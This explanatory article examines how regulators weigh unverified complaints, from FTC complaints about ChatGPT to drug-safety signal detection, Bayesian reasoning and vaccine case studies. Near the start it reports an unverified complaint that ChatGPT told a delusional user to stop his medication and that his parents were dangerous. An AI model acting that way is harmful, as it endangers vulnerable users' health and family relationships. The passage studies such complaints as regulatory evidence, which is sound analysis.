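# Unverified complaints as a trigger for regulating AI systems

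## What is an unverified complaint, and what can it set in motion?

An unverified complaint is an unchecked claim that a product caused harm or broke a rule. It may come from a user, a relative, a rival company or a campaign group. Agencies that oversee medicines, cars and consumer sales have relied on such complaints for decades, and those that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) now receive them too. A complaint may be accurate, mistaken or invented, and an agency usually has to decide what to do before it can tell which.

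The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, received one such complaint in March 2025. Gizmodo published its text in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, an article based on a year of complaints about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information request. A woman in her fifties in Utah reported that her son was going through a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had paid OpenAI nothing. She wanted the advice to stop but could not find a contact number for the company.

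The FTC therefore knew that someone had complained, when and from which state, which product she blamed and what she wanted. It removed personal details before releasing the record, so it may also have known how to reach her. The record left a good deal open:

- whether the son had a diagnosis, and whether his delusions began before he used ChatGPT;
- what he typed and what ChatGPT answered, since the published record includes no transcript;
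- whether his mother had read the conversations herself or heard about them from a son who was, by her own account, delusional;
- whether he stopped taking the medication, and whether he would have stopped anyway;
- whether the same thing was happening to anyone else.

### Terms

Lawyers also use "complaint" for the document that opens a lawsuit, such as the one the Florida Attorney General (2026) filed against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. That kind of complaint sets out a plaintiff's legal case, unlike the statement the woman in Utah made.

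A *signal* is a pattern in reports that justifies further inquiry but does not by itself show cause. The term comes from drug safety. The European Union collects reports of suspected side effects in a database called EudraVigilance. Its rules headed *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database* define a signal as information suggesting a new, potentially causal link that is likely enough "to justify verificatory action".

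An event is a *verified incident* when someone has checked, against records, logs or tests, that it happened and what part the product played in it. Much of what people call incident data doesn't meet this standard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held 962 incidents in March 2025. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, as quoted in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Its entries are based on media reports, which editors review before adding them, so an entry can describe an event that nobody has confirmed.

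*Exposure* is how many people used a product, and how much. Without it, a count of complaints cannot be converted into a rate. Gizmodo received 93 complaints at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, or about one complaint per 7.5 million users. That figure is nearly meaningless because the users were spread around the world while the complaints went to an American agency, and the user count doesn't show how long or for what purpose anyone used the product. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) identifies better exposure reporting as one requirement for accurate monitoring of AI harm.

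The *reporting rate* is the share of harmed people who report. It is usually unknown, and it changes over time. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) cites research that put it at 4.8% for victims of mass-market fraud, counting reports to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private complaint service). At that rate, each complaint represents about 21 victims. The uncertainty is large even in this well-studied field. People aged 60 and over reported fraud losses of nearly $2.4 billion in 2024, and the agency estimates their true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on assumptions about under-reporting. There is little reason to apply the 4.8% to chatbots, because a person experiencing a delusion may not think anything is wrong, while a fraud victim generally finds out that the money is gone.

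In such cases a relative may be the only one who reports. Among reports made directly to the FTC in 2024, someone else filed 15.8% of those about people aged 80 and over, but under 4% in every age group below 70. Third-party reports also involved larger losses, with a median of $6,000 for the oldest group, compared with $1,650 for that group as a whole. If chatbot complaints follow the same pattern, those from relatives will tend to involve more severe cases.

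### Degrees of verification

"Verified" can mean four different things, and an agency needs to check each one separately because establishing one may reveal nothing about the others.

1. **Did the event happen?** In the Utah case, medical records and a conversation with the son or his doctor could show whether he had delusions and whether he missed his medication.
2. **Was the product involved?** The chat logs would show what ChatGPT told him.
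3. **Did the product cause the harm?** His mother's concern was that ChatGPT was making existing delusions worse. To confirm that, someone would have to judge how the illness would have gone without it, and no log contains the answer.
4. **Are other people at risk?** This depends on how the product behaves with other users, and on how many of them resemble her son.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for collecting users' reports about AI systems, but concedes that one person's bad experience does not necessarily imply a problem with the system. Judging every case alone, however, can miss a pattern across cases. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. On the paper's severity scale, a single image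 might score 2 or 3, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. According to the paper, AI rules mostly assess incidents one by one, whereas the EU requires financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

An agency does not have to answer the four questions in order. It could give ChatGPT prompts typical of a delusional user and see whether the chatbot advises against medication. If it does, that would be strong evidence on the fourth question but would not help answer the first, because the woman's account of her son could still be wrong.

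Drug regulators have turned this gradation into a procedure. Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance, *GVP Module IX*, staff detect a signal, validate and confirm it, decide how urgent it is, analyse and assess it, and only then recommend action.

### What a regulator can do

The steps a regulator can take differ in how much they burden other people and in how easily the regulator can undo them. Few agencies can take all of these steps.

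| Step | What the regulator does | Who pays if the complaint is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Stores the complaint where staff can search it with others | Almost nobody |
| Ask the company | Sends questions or requests documents | The company, in staff and legal time |
| Investigate | Takes testimony, examines logs, tests the product | The company, and the cases the agency's staff had to put aside |
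| Warn the public | Publishes a risk and advice to users | The company, in sales and reputation; users who give up something useful |
| Restrict | Limits who may use the product or how, or suspends it for a time | The company, and users who lose access |
| Recall or ban | Takes the product off the market | The same people, for longer and with less chance of reversal |

Most complaints to the FTC get no further than the first row. In *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, from the news site FedScoop, a spokesperson for the agency said it does not respond to each complaint and uses them "to help target our investigatory resources". *How We Use and Share Your Data*, a page of the international complaint site econsumer.gov, says that the agencies with access to a complaint may never open it, but that some other agencies must investigate every complaint they get.

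The law requires much less evidence to start an inquiry than to impose a remedy, as the FTC's powers show. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the agency may issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory order for documents, testimony or written answers, whenever it has reason to believe that someone *may have* relevant information. It can do this before opening any proceeding, and it need not believe that the recipient broke the law. OpenAI has information about what ChatGPT tells its users, so a single complaint like the Utah one would seem to be enough. The FTC (2025), in a memo about its legal authority, describes a still looser power to order companies to answer questions for broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. Courts have long accepted such demands. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order requiring companies to file new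 reports simply so that the agency could check whether they were still complying with an earlier decree.

To bring a case, the FTC must meet a higher standard: it needs "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. If the company contests the charges, staff must prove them before an administrative law judge in a trial-type hearing. The company can appeal to the full Commission and then to a federal court. An order to stop the practice generally becomes binding 60 days after the agency serves it, and the agency must sue separately to seek financial penalties for disobeying it. To win refunds for consumers, the agency must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency can ask a court to halt conduct while its own case is pending, but a judge must still approve the restriction. Companies also have some protection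 during an investigation, since they can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel a demand for information, and the agency must go to court to enforce one.

### False alarms and missed harms

A *false positive* is an alarm about a product that did not cause the harm. A *false negative* is a real harm that raised no alarm, or none that anyone acted on. The two errors hurt different people. A false positive hurts the company first, and the company knows exactly what it has lost and whom to blame. It hurts some users as well. One complaint in FedScoop's collection, also unverified, like the one from Utah, came from a person who said that OpenAI's removal of an older model, GPT-4o, had undone progress in psychiatric treatment. If a regulator had forced that removal because of a false alarm, the regulator would have caused the damage.

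The people a product harms after a false negative are scattered, may never connect the harm with the product, and cannot lobby the agency beforehand because they do not yet know they will be harmed. An agency that responds mainly to pressure will therefore tend to hear more about its false positives, at least until a missed harm becomes a scandal.

The harm from either error varies. A false positive that leads to a letter takes up a few days of a lawyer's time, while one that leads to a ban may put a company out of business. So it makes sense to accept many more false positives for the lighter steps, though deciding exactly where to set each threshold is harder.

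### How far one complaint should move an opinion

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. If $H$ is the claim that the harm is real and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The first term on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the evidence came in. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the harm is real than if it is not.

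Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain chatbot worsens delusions in some users, which is odds of 1 to 99. The official then receives a complaint that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 99, a probability of 2.9%. The official's estimate has nearly tripled, but the claim is still very probably false. To raise the original odds to even, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

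Several complaints together can raise the probability enough. Two with a likelihood ratio of 3 each bring it to 8%, four to 45% and five to 71%. These figures hold only if the complaints are independent. If the second person complained only because of a news story about the first, and would have done so whether or not the chatbot was at fault, the second complaint has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

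A ratio of 3 may also be too high for one complaint about a very popular product. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will have psychotic episodes whatever the chatbot does, and some of their parents will blame the chatbot. At least one complaint like the Utah one was almost certain either way, so its arrival is weak evidence. The details of a complaint, or many more complaints than one would otherwise expect, can be stronger evidence.

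When few people report harm, a lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a product is safe. Fraud victims have a 4.8% chance of complaining. If a product harmed ten people and each independently had that same chance, there would be a 61% probability that none of them complained.

### Why legislatures rely on complaints at all

Lawmakers build systems around complaints even though a single complaint proves little. The usual explanation comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which describes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses the distinction. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, as in annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that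 let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse agencies of breaches and seek remedies. The manual's example of fire alarm oversight is from 2014, when news media and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care, and Congress responded with investigations and a new law.

Fire alarms take little effort from the legislature, because the people who raise them do the monitoring. They also cover more conduct than a patrol could, and the prospect of an alarm may deter misconduct. The same reasoning applies when an agency oversees companies. Lawmakers have already extended it to AI. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) cites Articles 85 and 87 of the EU's AI Act, which deal with reports of harm from individuals, and a United Nations resolution that encourages reporting by users and third parties.

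Later work has found problems with the idea. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* presents the economist Canice Prendergast's argument that public bodies rely on consumer complaints because they have few other measures of staff performance. But people complain selectively. Cameron and Gordon (2021), summarising Prendergast in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, write that students protest about grades that are unexpectedly low but never about those that are too high. They also describe a "boy who cried wolf" problem, in which a watcher with extreme views sounds the alarm so often that the authority stops listening. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* adds that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when their political overseers rely on signals too coarse for the complexity of the subject.

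Cameron and Gordon model elections, where a challenger has a strong incentive to accuse the incumbent. A company that reports its competitor has a similar incentive. Cameron and Gordon find that such an accuser can be very informative, but only if the audience can verify the accusation with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused calls it fake, and the audience often disregards it.

Complaints about chatbots only partly meet that condition. Unlike most drug reactions, a conversation leaves a written record, but the company and the user hold it, so the agency has to ask for it. Sometimes the user's copy is already gone. One person in FedScoop's collection, who accused ChatGPT of making an abhorrent remark during a conversation about a son's funeral, had deleted every conversation at once but said that screenshots remained.

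## How do drug-safety agencies turn unchecked reports into signals?

A drug regulator learns of a suspected side effect from a form, not a transcript. A doctor, a patient or a drug company enters a medicine, an event and whatever else they know about the case. An unsolicited report that a medicine or vaccine may have caused harm is called a *spontaneous report*. An agency that receives over a million of these a year cannot investigate each one, so it looks for patterns across all of them, and its medical staff examine the few that stand out.

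### Intake, duplicates and coding

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the EudraVigilance database. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines received in 2025, about three-quarters of them spontaneous. Drug companies sent 86% and national regulators the rest, so most reports passed through a company that must forward them by law but has an interest in its product not being at fault. Only about 6% came originally from patients or consumers in Europe.

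Reports outnumber patients, partly because people send follow-ups, and the 2025 reports concerned only about 1.13 million individual cases. The same case can also be reported twice, for example when a doctor tells both the regulator and the manufacturer. EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates during the year and created 106,666 master reports from duplicated data, about double the 2024 figure. Part of the increase came from a change to its matching algorithm, so the number of known duplicates depends on how well the agency detects them.

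Coders then translate each account into standard terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EMA both use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) points out that reporters often name the drug in free text, and that coders may record the same event under one term or several. Splitting an event across terms can hide a problem. If coders spread eight reports of the same liver injury evenly over four terms, each term has only two reports, and common screening rules require three.

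### Comparing one drug's reports with all the others

Software next counts how often each drug appears with each event. EMA generated 14,555 screening reports of this kind in 2025, covering 2,799 substances.

A raw count means little, because a widely used drug will collect many reports of all kinds of events. Agencies therefore use *disproportionality*, which compares how often an event appears in one product's reports with how often it appears in all other products' reports. For example, if a database holds 400 reports for drug X, including 20 of event E, and 100,000 reports for other drugs, including 1,000 of E, then E appears in 5% of the reports for X and 1% of the reports for other drugs.

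| | Reports naming E | Reports not naming E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| Other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides E's share of drug X's reports by its share of the other reports:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/400}{1{,}000/100{,}000} = 5$$

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

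$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{20 \times 99{,}000}{380 \times 1{,}000} \approx 5.2$$

The two results are close because E is uncommon in both groups. A 95% confidence interval for the ROR comes from

$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}\right)$$

which here runs from 3.3 to 8.2. This interval allows for chance and nothing else. If 8 of the 20 reports were undetected duplicates, the true PRR would be 3.1.

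Neither ratio measures risk, though "five times" is easy to misread that way. The table doesn't show how many people took drug X, so the 20 cases might have occurred among 5,000 users or 5 million. The ratios also depend on what else people report about the drug. If 400 more reports about drug X came in, all for headaches, E's share of the drug's reports would fall from 5% to 2.5% and the PRR would halve, even though E was just as common among users as before. If a drug doubled the risk of every event and people reported as usual, its PRR would be about 1 for each event.

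Small counts cause a different problem, because a single report can produce a high ratio. Suppose the rest of the database implies 0.05 expected reports for a rare pair of drug and event, and one report arrives. The raw ratio is 20. Bayesian measures pull such ratios back towards 1 until more reports accumulate. The *information component* (IC), which Fusaroli and colleagues use, adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count before dividing, which reduces the ratio in this example to 2.7. With 200 reports against an expected 10, the raw ratio is also 20, but the adjusted ratio is still 19. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the adjusted ratio, so zero means as many reports as expected and each additional point means a doubling.

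The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) does something similar with a different calculation. It uses all the pairs in the database to estimate how large such ratios usually are, then blends each pair's own ratio with that general pattern. The fewer reports a pair has, the more the general pattern counts. Both methods reduce false alarms but may miss some weaker signals.

*Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a study of FDA reports on a class of heart and kidney drugs, applies these common thresholds:

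| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared value of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| EBGM | Lower limit (the 5th percentile, EBGM05) above 2 |

Chi-squared measures how hard it is to explain the excess by chance, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance level. Drug X has a value of about 63. Evans, Waller and Davis proposed the PRR rule in 2001 after trying it on British reports for 15 new drugs. Of the 481 pairs that passed, 70% were already known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further evaluation. All these cut-offs are conventions, and analysts vary them.

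A drug and an event can be reported together more often than expected for reasons other than the drug's effects. In VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of stroke with insulin, against an expected 114. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that recorded diabetes, the excess disappeared, with 81 strokes against an expected 166.

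The same kind of error can hide an excess. Most people who take finasteride are men, but the comparison group included so many women that the database as a whole showed no clear excess of breast cancer reports for the drug (59 reports, 47 expected). Among men, there were 47 reports where 1 was expected. It is still unclear whether finasteride is the cause, because studies using disease registries have reached conflicting conclusions.

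Reports about one drug can also hide a problem with another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can cause a breakdown of muscle called rhabdomyolysis, and they account for 43% of the reports of it in VigiBase. Those reports raised the expected number for other drugs so much that an excess for the antidepressant venlafaxine became visible only in 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the excess appeared in the data for 2003. Publicity and lawsuits also distort these comparisons by changing who reports.

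### Clinical review and decision

EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025 for substances in medicines with EU-wide authorisation. Statistical screening of EudraVigilance produced 68% of them and the scientific literature 27%. Reviewers go back to the individual reports for details missing from the counts: whether the event began at a plausible time after the first dose, stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and came back when the patient restarted, and whether another illness or medicine explains it better.

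EMA closed 894 of the 1,201 without validating them, kept 99 under observation and was still working on 175 at the end of the year. The remaining 33, or 2.7%, went to its Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which recommends what to do.

*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) compared 101 signals that led PRAC to change a medicine's official information for doctors and patients with 71 that PRAC closed without action, all from 2012 to 2016. Disproportionality made no detectable difference. Of the signals with it, 56% led to a change, compared with 60% of those without it. Signals were much more likely to lead to a change if they had evidence from at least three types of source, such as case reports, clinical trials and animal studies. Of the 20 signals with this much support,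 18 led to a change. Signals were also more likely to lead to a change if they had a plausible biological mechanism, involved a serious event, or concerned a drug no more than five years old.

The statistics can still be useful for screening, which may have helped many of the study's signals reach the committee in the first place. But the finding suggests that a high ratio is a poor reason to prefer one signal over another once clinicians have looked at both. The study also measures which signals persuaded PRAC, which is not quite the same as which signals were real. If the committee tends to trust signals with a known mechanism, mechanism will predict its decisions even where the mechanism is wrong.

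Spontaneous reports alone can still be enough to prompt a change. They were the only evidence for 43% of the signals that led to one. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two-thirds of the US FDA's major drug-safety actions in 2009, including withdrawals and the most prominent kind of warning, relied on such reports. US law lets the FDA add a warning when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association with a drug", but doesn't specify how much evidence is reasonable.

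The FDA's options after evaluating a signal include doing nothing, changing the drug's label, gathering more data, requiring a plan to manage the risk and taking the drug off the market. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a web page with quarterly lists of drugs under evaluation, lists these options. The agency warns that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean it has the risk, and it does not suggest that patients stop taking the drug during the evaluation.

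### How many signals hold up

The European Medicines Agency's safety committee, PRAC, assessed 60 signals in 2025, 33 from the agency and 27 from national regulators. Of the 39 signals decided by the end of the year, 26 (two-thirds) led to changes in product information, for effects ranging from eyelash growth to circulatory shock. Another 12 needed only routine monitoring, and one led to a fuller formal review. The remaining 21 were still open.

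The share that leads to a label change is much smaller when counted from the earlier stage, potential signals. If EMA's own 33 signals fared like the 60 as a whole, about 14 of the 1,201 potential signals it reviewed led to a label change within the year, or 1.2%. The trade publication Citeline reported a similar pattern for PRAC's first six years, with 26,000 potential signals assessed and 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes. Not all of the other 98% or so were false alarms, because staff also close a potential signal when the side effect is already on the label or the reports contain too little information to judge.

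FDA staff select signals before the agency publishes them, so the published signals resemble PRAC's more than EMA's initial 1,201. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) covers the 603 signals that the FDA posted from 2008 to 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, and 322 of those (78%) led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change.

However, FDA action on a signal is weaker evidence of a real risk than independent confirmation. The same study looked for independent research on a subset of signals from 2014 and 2015. It found relevant publications for 57 resolved signals, and at least one study corroborated the FDA's decision for 17 of them. Sentinel, the FDA's own programme for checking safety questions in health records, had published relevant assessments for four signals, none of which corroborated the FDA's decision. The FDA may have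 had evidence it did not publish, or it may have acted on too little. For some very rare reactions, better evidence may never become available, and *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that unchecked reports can be the only safety information.

Signals from outside the agencies are confirmed less often. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) followed 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had published on the basis of disproportionality. It found no later study that confirmed any of them. A later study of one, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, reported no association. The other 55 were unresolved, so they can't be called false positives.

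Companies sent European regulators 61 stand-alone signals between February 2018 and December 2025. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies also report safety findings by other routes, so it is hard to judge their performance from these figures. The EU has since dropped the requirement to send such notifications.

### Acting on a handful of reports

Vaccines offer something most drug databases lack, which is a fairly good count of doses and dates. That allows an *observed-versus-expected* analysis, which compares the number of cases after vaccination with the number that would have happened anyway:

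$$\text{expected cases} = \text{background rate} \times \text{doses} \times \text{length of the risk window}$$

The vaccine RotaShield shows both the value and the main weakness of this calculation. The FDA licensed it in August 1998 against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 7, 1999, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

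Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. In New York, before the vaccine, 51 infants per 100,000 went to hospital with the condition each year. Multiplying that rate by 1.5 million doses and a window of 7 days out of 365 gives about 15 cases expected by chance. The 12 reported cases were slightly fewer than that.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) nevertheless recommended on July 16, with good reason, that doctors postpone using the vaccine. The observed figure included only reported cases, while the expected figure included all cases. If fewer than about 80% of cases reached VAERS, the true number was already above expectation, and few people would assume reporting that complete. Trials before licensing had found five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 others, too few to be conclusive. Early data from California and Minnesota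 also suggested a higher risk. Waiting would do little harm, because in most of the country the rotavirus season was still months away.

The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. Murphy and colleagues confirmed the link in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001 by comparing 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. They found that the odds of intussusception 3 to 14 days after the first dose were about 22 times as high as without the vaccine, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. Although the link was real, the withdrawal left American infants without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

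The second case involved even fewer reports. On April 13, 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports among more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and had low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Their symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after vaccination, and one woman had died.

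Clots in those veins also occur without a vaccine. At one case per 100,000 people a year, a rate within the range of published estimates, 6.8 million people would have two or three cases in any two weeks, so six reports would be only a modest excess. The reports were much more striking because the patients also had low platelets, which doctors very rarely see together with these clots. European regulators had just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology, and VAERS held no such reports after about 180 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Each report therefore had a high likelihood ratio.

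The pause was also useful whether or not the vaccine was at fault. Doctors normally treat clots with heparin, which could make this condition worse, and the agencies needed to warn them quickly.

By April 23 investigators had confirmed 15 cases, 13 of them in women under 50, among nearly 8 million doses. The rate for women aged 18 to 49 was about 7 cases per million doses. The agencies lifted the pause that day and added a warning. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and in May the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different vaccine.

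In both episodes the agencies chose a step they could reverse, at a time when people had other protection or could wait for it. The same number of reports would have been a much weaker reason to suspend a medicine whose users had no alternative. The reports would also have been weaker evidence if they had described headaches, which millions of people have every week regardless of what medicines they take.

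### Reading a signal as proof

Readers often take a disproportionality analysis as proof that the drug caused the event. Bernardeau, Revol and colleagues (2025), in *Are Causal Statements Reported in Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses*, measured how often researchers do this. They read 622 studies that cited the 30 disproportionality analyses with the most online attention. Of the citing studies, 45.8% stated outright that the drug caused the event or raised its risk, and only about 26% correctly described the finding as a number of reports or a signal.

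The original authors share the blame, since nine of the 30 abstracts concluded with an unqualified causal claim and 27 described no limitations. An estimated 56% of citing studies claimed cause outright when the original abstract had done so, compared with 30% when the abstract had been careful, so better wording would help but would not solve the problem. Bernardeau and colleagues chose highly publicised analyses, many of them about Covid-19, and the error may be less common elsewhere. But the people making it were scientists writing for other scientists, and there is little reason to expect journalists or litigants to be more careful.

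The title of one paper on a group of diabetes drugs claimed an "increased incidence" of pancreatitis, which reports alone cannot establish. The journal withdrew the online version after a drug company raised concerns, and the printed version had a different title.

### The FDA's new database

Such analyses will soon be easier to produce. On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports it had kept in seven databases. Each year, the old systems processed about 6 million reports and cost roughly $37 million to run. The agency used to release reports quarterly, but AEMS publishes them in real time.

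| Older database | What it covers | Planned move to AEMS |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | Drugs, biological products, cosmetics, colour additives | March 2026 |
| VAERS | Vaccines | March 2026 |
| AERS (two databases) | Animal drugs and animal foods | March 2026 |
| MAUDE | Medical devices | May 2026 |
| HFCS | Human foods and dietary supplements | May 2026 |
| CTPAE | E-cigarettes and other tobacco products | May 2026 |

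The change affects VAERS less than the table implies. The CDC and FDA still run it jointly, and the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* notes that the VAERS website and reporting requirements stay the same. The device database seems to have remained in use past its planned end date, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published on August 18, still drew on it.

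The FDA warns users of the public dashboard that nobody has verified the information in the reports, and that many reports are duplicates and some are incomplete. A report does not establish that the product caused the event, which may have come from the patient's illness or another drug. The reports also do not show how often an event occurs. The agency adds that the data "by themselves are not an indicator of the safety profile of a product", and advises patients to talk to their doctor before stopping or changing a medicine.

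These warnings are accurate, but Bernardeau and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that readers will heed them. Loke and colleagues point out that online calculators turn report counts into a ratio within seconds, which lets a researcher run hundreds of comparisons and publish the few that look alarming. At the 5% significance level, 200 comparisons with no real effect would produce about ten apparent findings. The FDA also plans to use AEMS for consumer complaints, whistleblower submissions and reports of regulatory misconduct, so staff will handle these in the same system as reports from doctors and manufacturers.

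## How far do reports follow publicity and lawsuits instead of harm?

The number of reports about a medicine depends on how many people it harms and on how many of them, or their doctors, report the harm. A news story, an official warning or a lawsuit can change how many people report harm without changing how many are harmed. Some of these changes in reporting badly distort the screening ratios, while others barely affect them.

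### Most reactions go unreported

Researchers measure under-reporting by searching intensively for side effects in a group of patients and checking how many reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

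An agency that accepted the 94% figure would multiply the number of reports by about 17, but the range from 82% to 98% gives multipliers from about 6 to 50. Other figures vary just as widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, in which only 4% of cases reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. A multiplier from one country or hospital is therefore a poor guide to another.

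Part of the variation in reporting comes from the people who could report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals know and think about reporting. *Methodological Challenges in the Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting System* (Bai, 2025) adds that people are more likely to report an event if it is severe or notorious, or if they already suspect the drug.

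Under-reporting distorts the ratios less than the counts. If people report 5% of all events for all drugs, the reporting odds ratio is the same as if they reported everything, because the 5% cancels out. The ratio also stays the same if people report strokes more readily than headaches to the same degree for every drug, or one drug's side effects more readily than another's to the same degree for every event. It shifts when people become more likely to report one particular event with one particular drug, for example because of a warning that the drug may cause that event.

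### Do new products attract a burst of reports?

In 1984 J.C.P. Weber found that side-effect reports for seven anti-inflammatory drugs in the United Kingdom peaked at the end of the second year after approval and then declined, a pattern now called the *Weber effect*. If all drugs followed it, comparing a two-year-old drug with a ten-year-old one would make the newer drug look worse than it is. But British guidelines at the time told doctors to watch especially for side effects during a drug's first two years, which may explain much of the timing. Weber also attributed the decline to fewer reports of mild reactions and found that reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant, which later accounts often leave out.

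The peak in reports is now uncommon. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, followed 62 drugs approved in the US from 2006 to 2010, which had 334,984 reports in total. Reports typically rose for three quarters and then stayed level for about three years. Of the 42 drugs with a long enough record, six had a significant decline after the second year. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, found the classic pattern in none of 15 cancer drugs. *Diverging Safety Signals* found it in one of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, using European data.

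Sales of a new drug usually grow, so if the number of reports stays the same, the number per user falls. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on use. Arora and colleagues estimated use for seven of their drugs by dividing company sales by the drug's price. For five of the seven, reports per unit sold fell in the second year. The estimates are crude and the sample is small, but they suggest that doctors and patients may still report more readily when a drug is new.

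### Warnings and news coverage

*Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings or lawsuits, with no rise in harm. The extra reports can be true. Take drug X from the earlier example, with 20 reports of event E among 400 and a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. Suppose those 20 reports came from 400 users who had the event, a reporting rate of 5%. A television programme about the drug then prompts another 60 of those users to report. Event E now makes up 80 of 460 reports, and the PRR is about 17. All 80 people had the event and nobody new has been harmed, but an analyst who saw only the ratio might think the problem had more than tripled.

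Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, tested whether FDA alerts have this effect. For 100 drugs, they compared the number of reports in the two quarters before an alert with the number in the two quarters after, then did the same with four quarters. For the drugs with enough history, they repeated the calculation around a sham alert, a date five quarters before the real one when the FDA had announced nothing.

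| What they counted | Period before and after | Median change, real alert | Median change, sham alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports on the drug (43 drugs) | 2 quarters | +1% | +9% |
| All reports on the drug (43 drugs) | 4 quarters | +5% | +30% |
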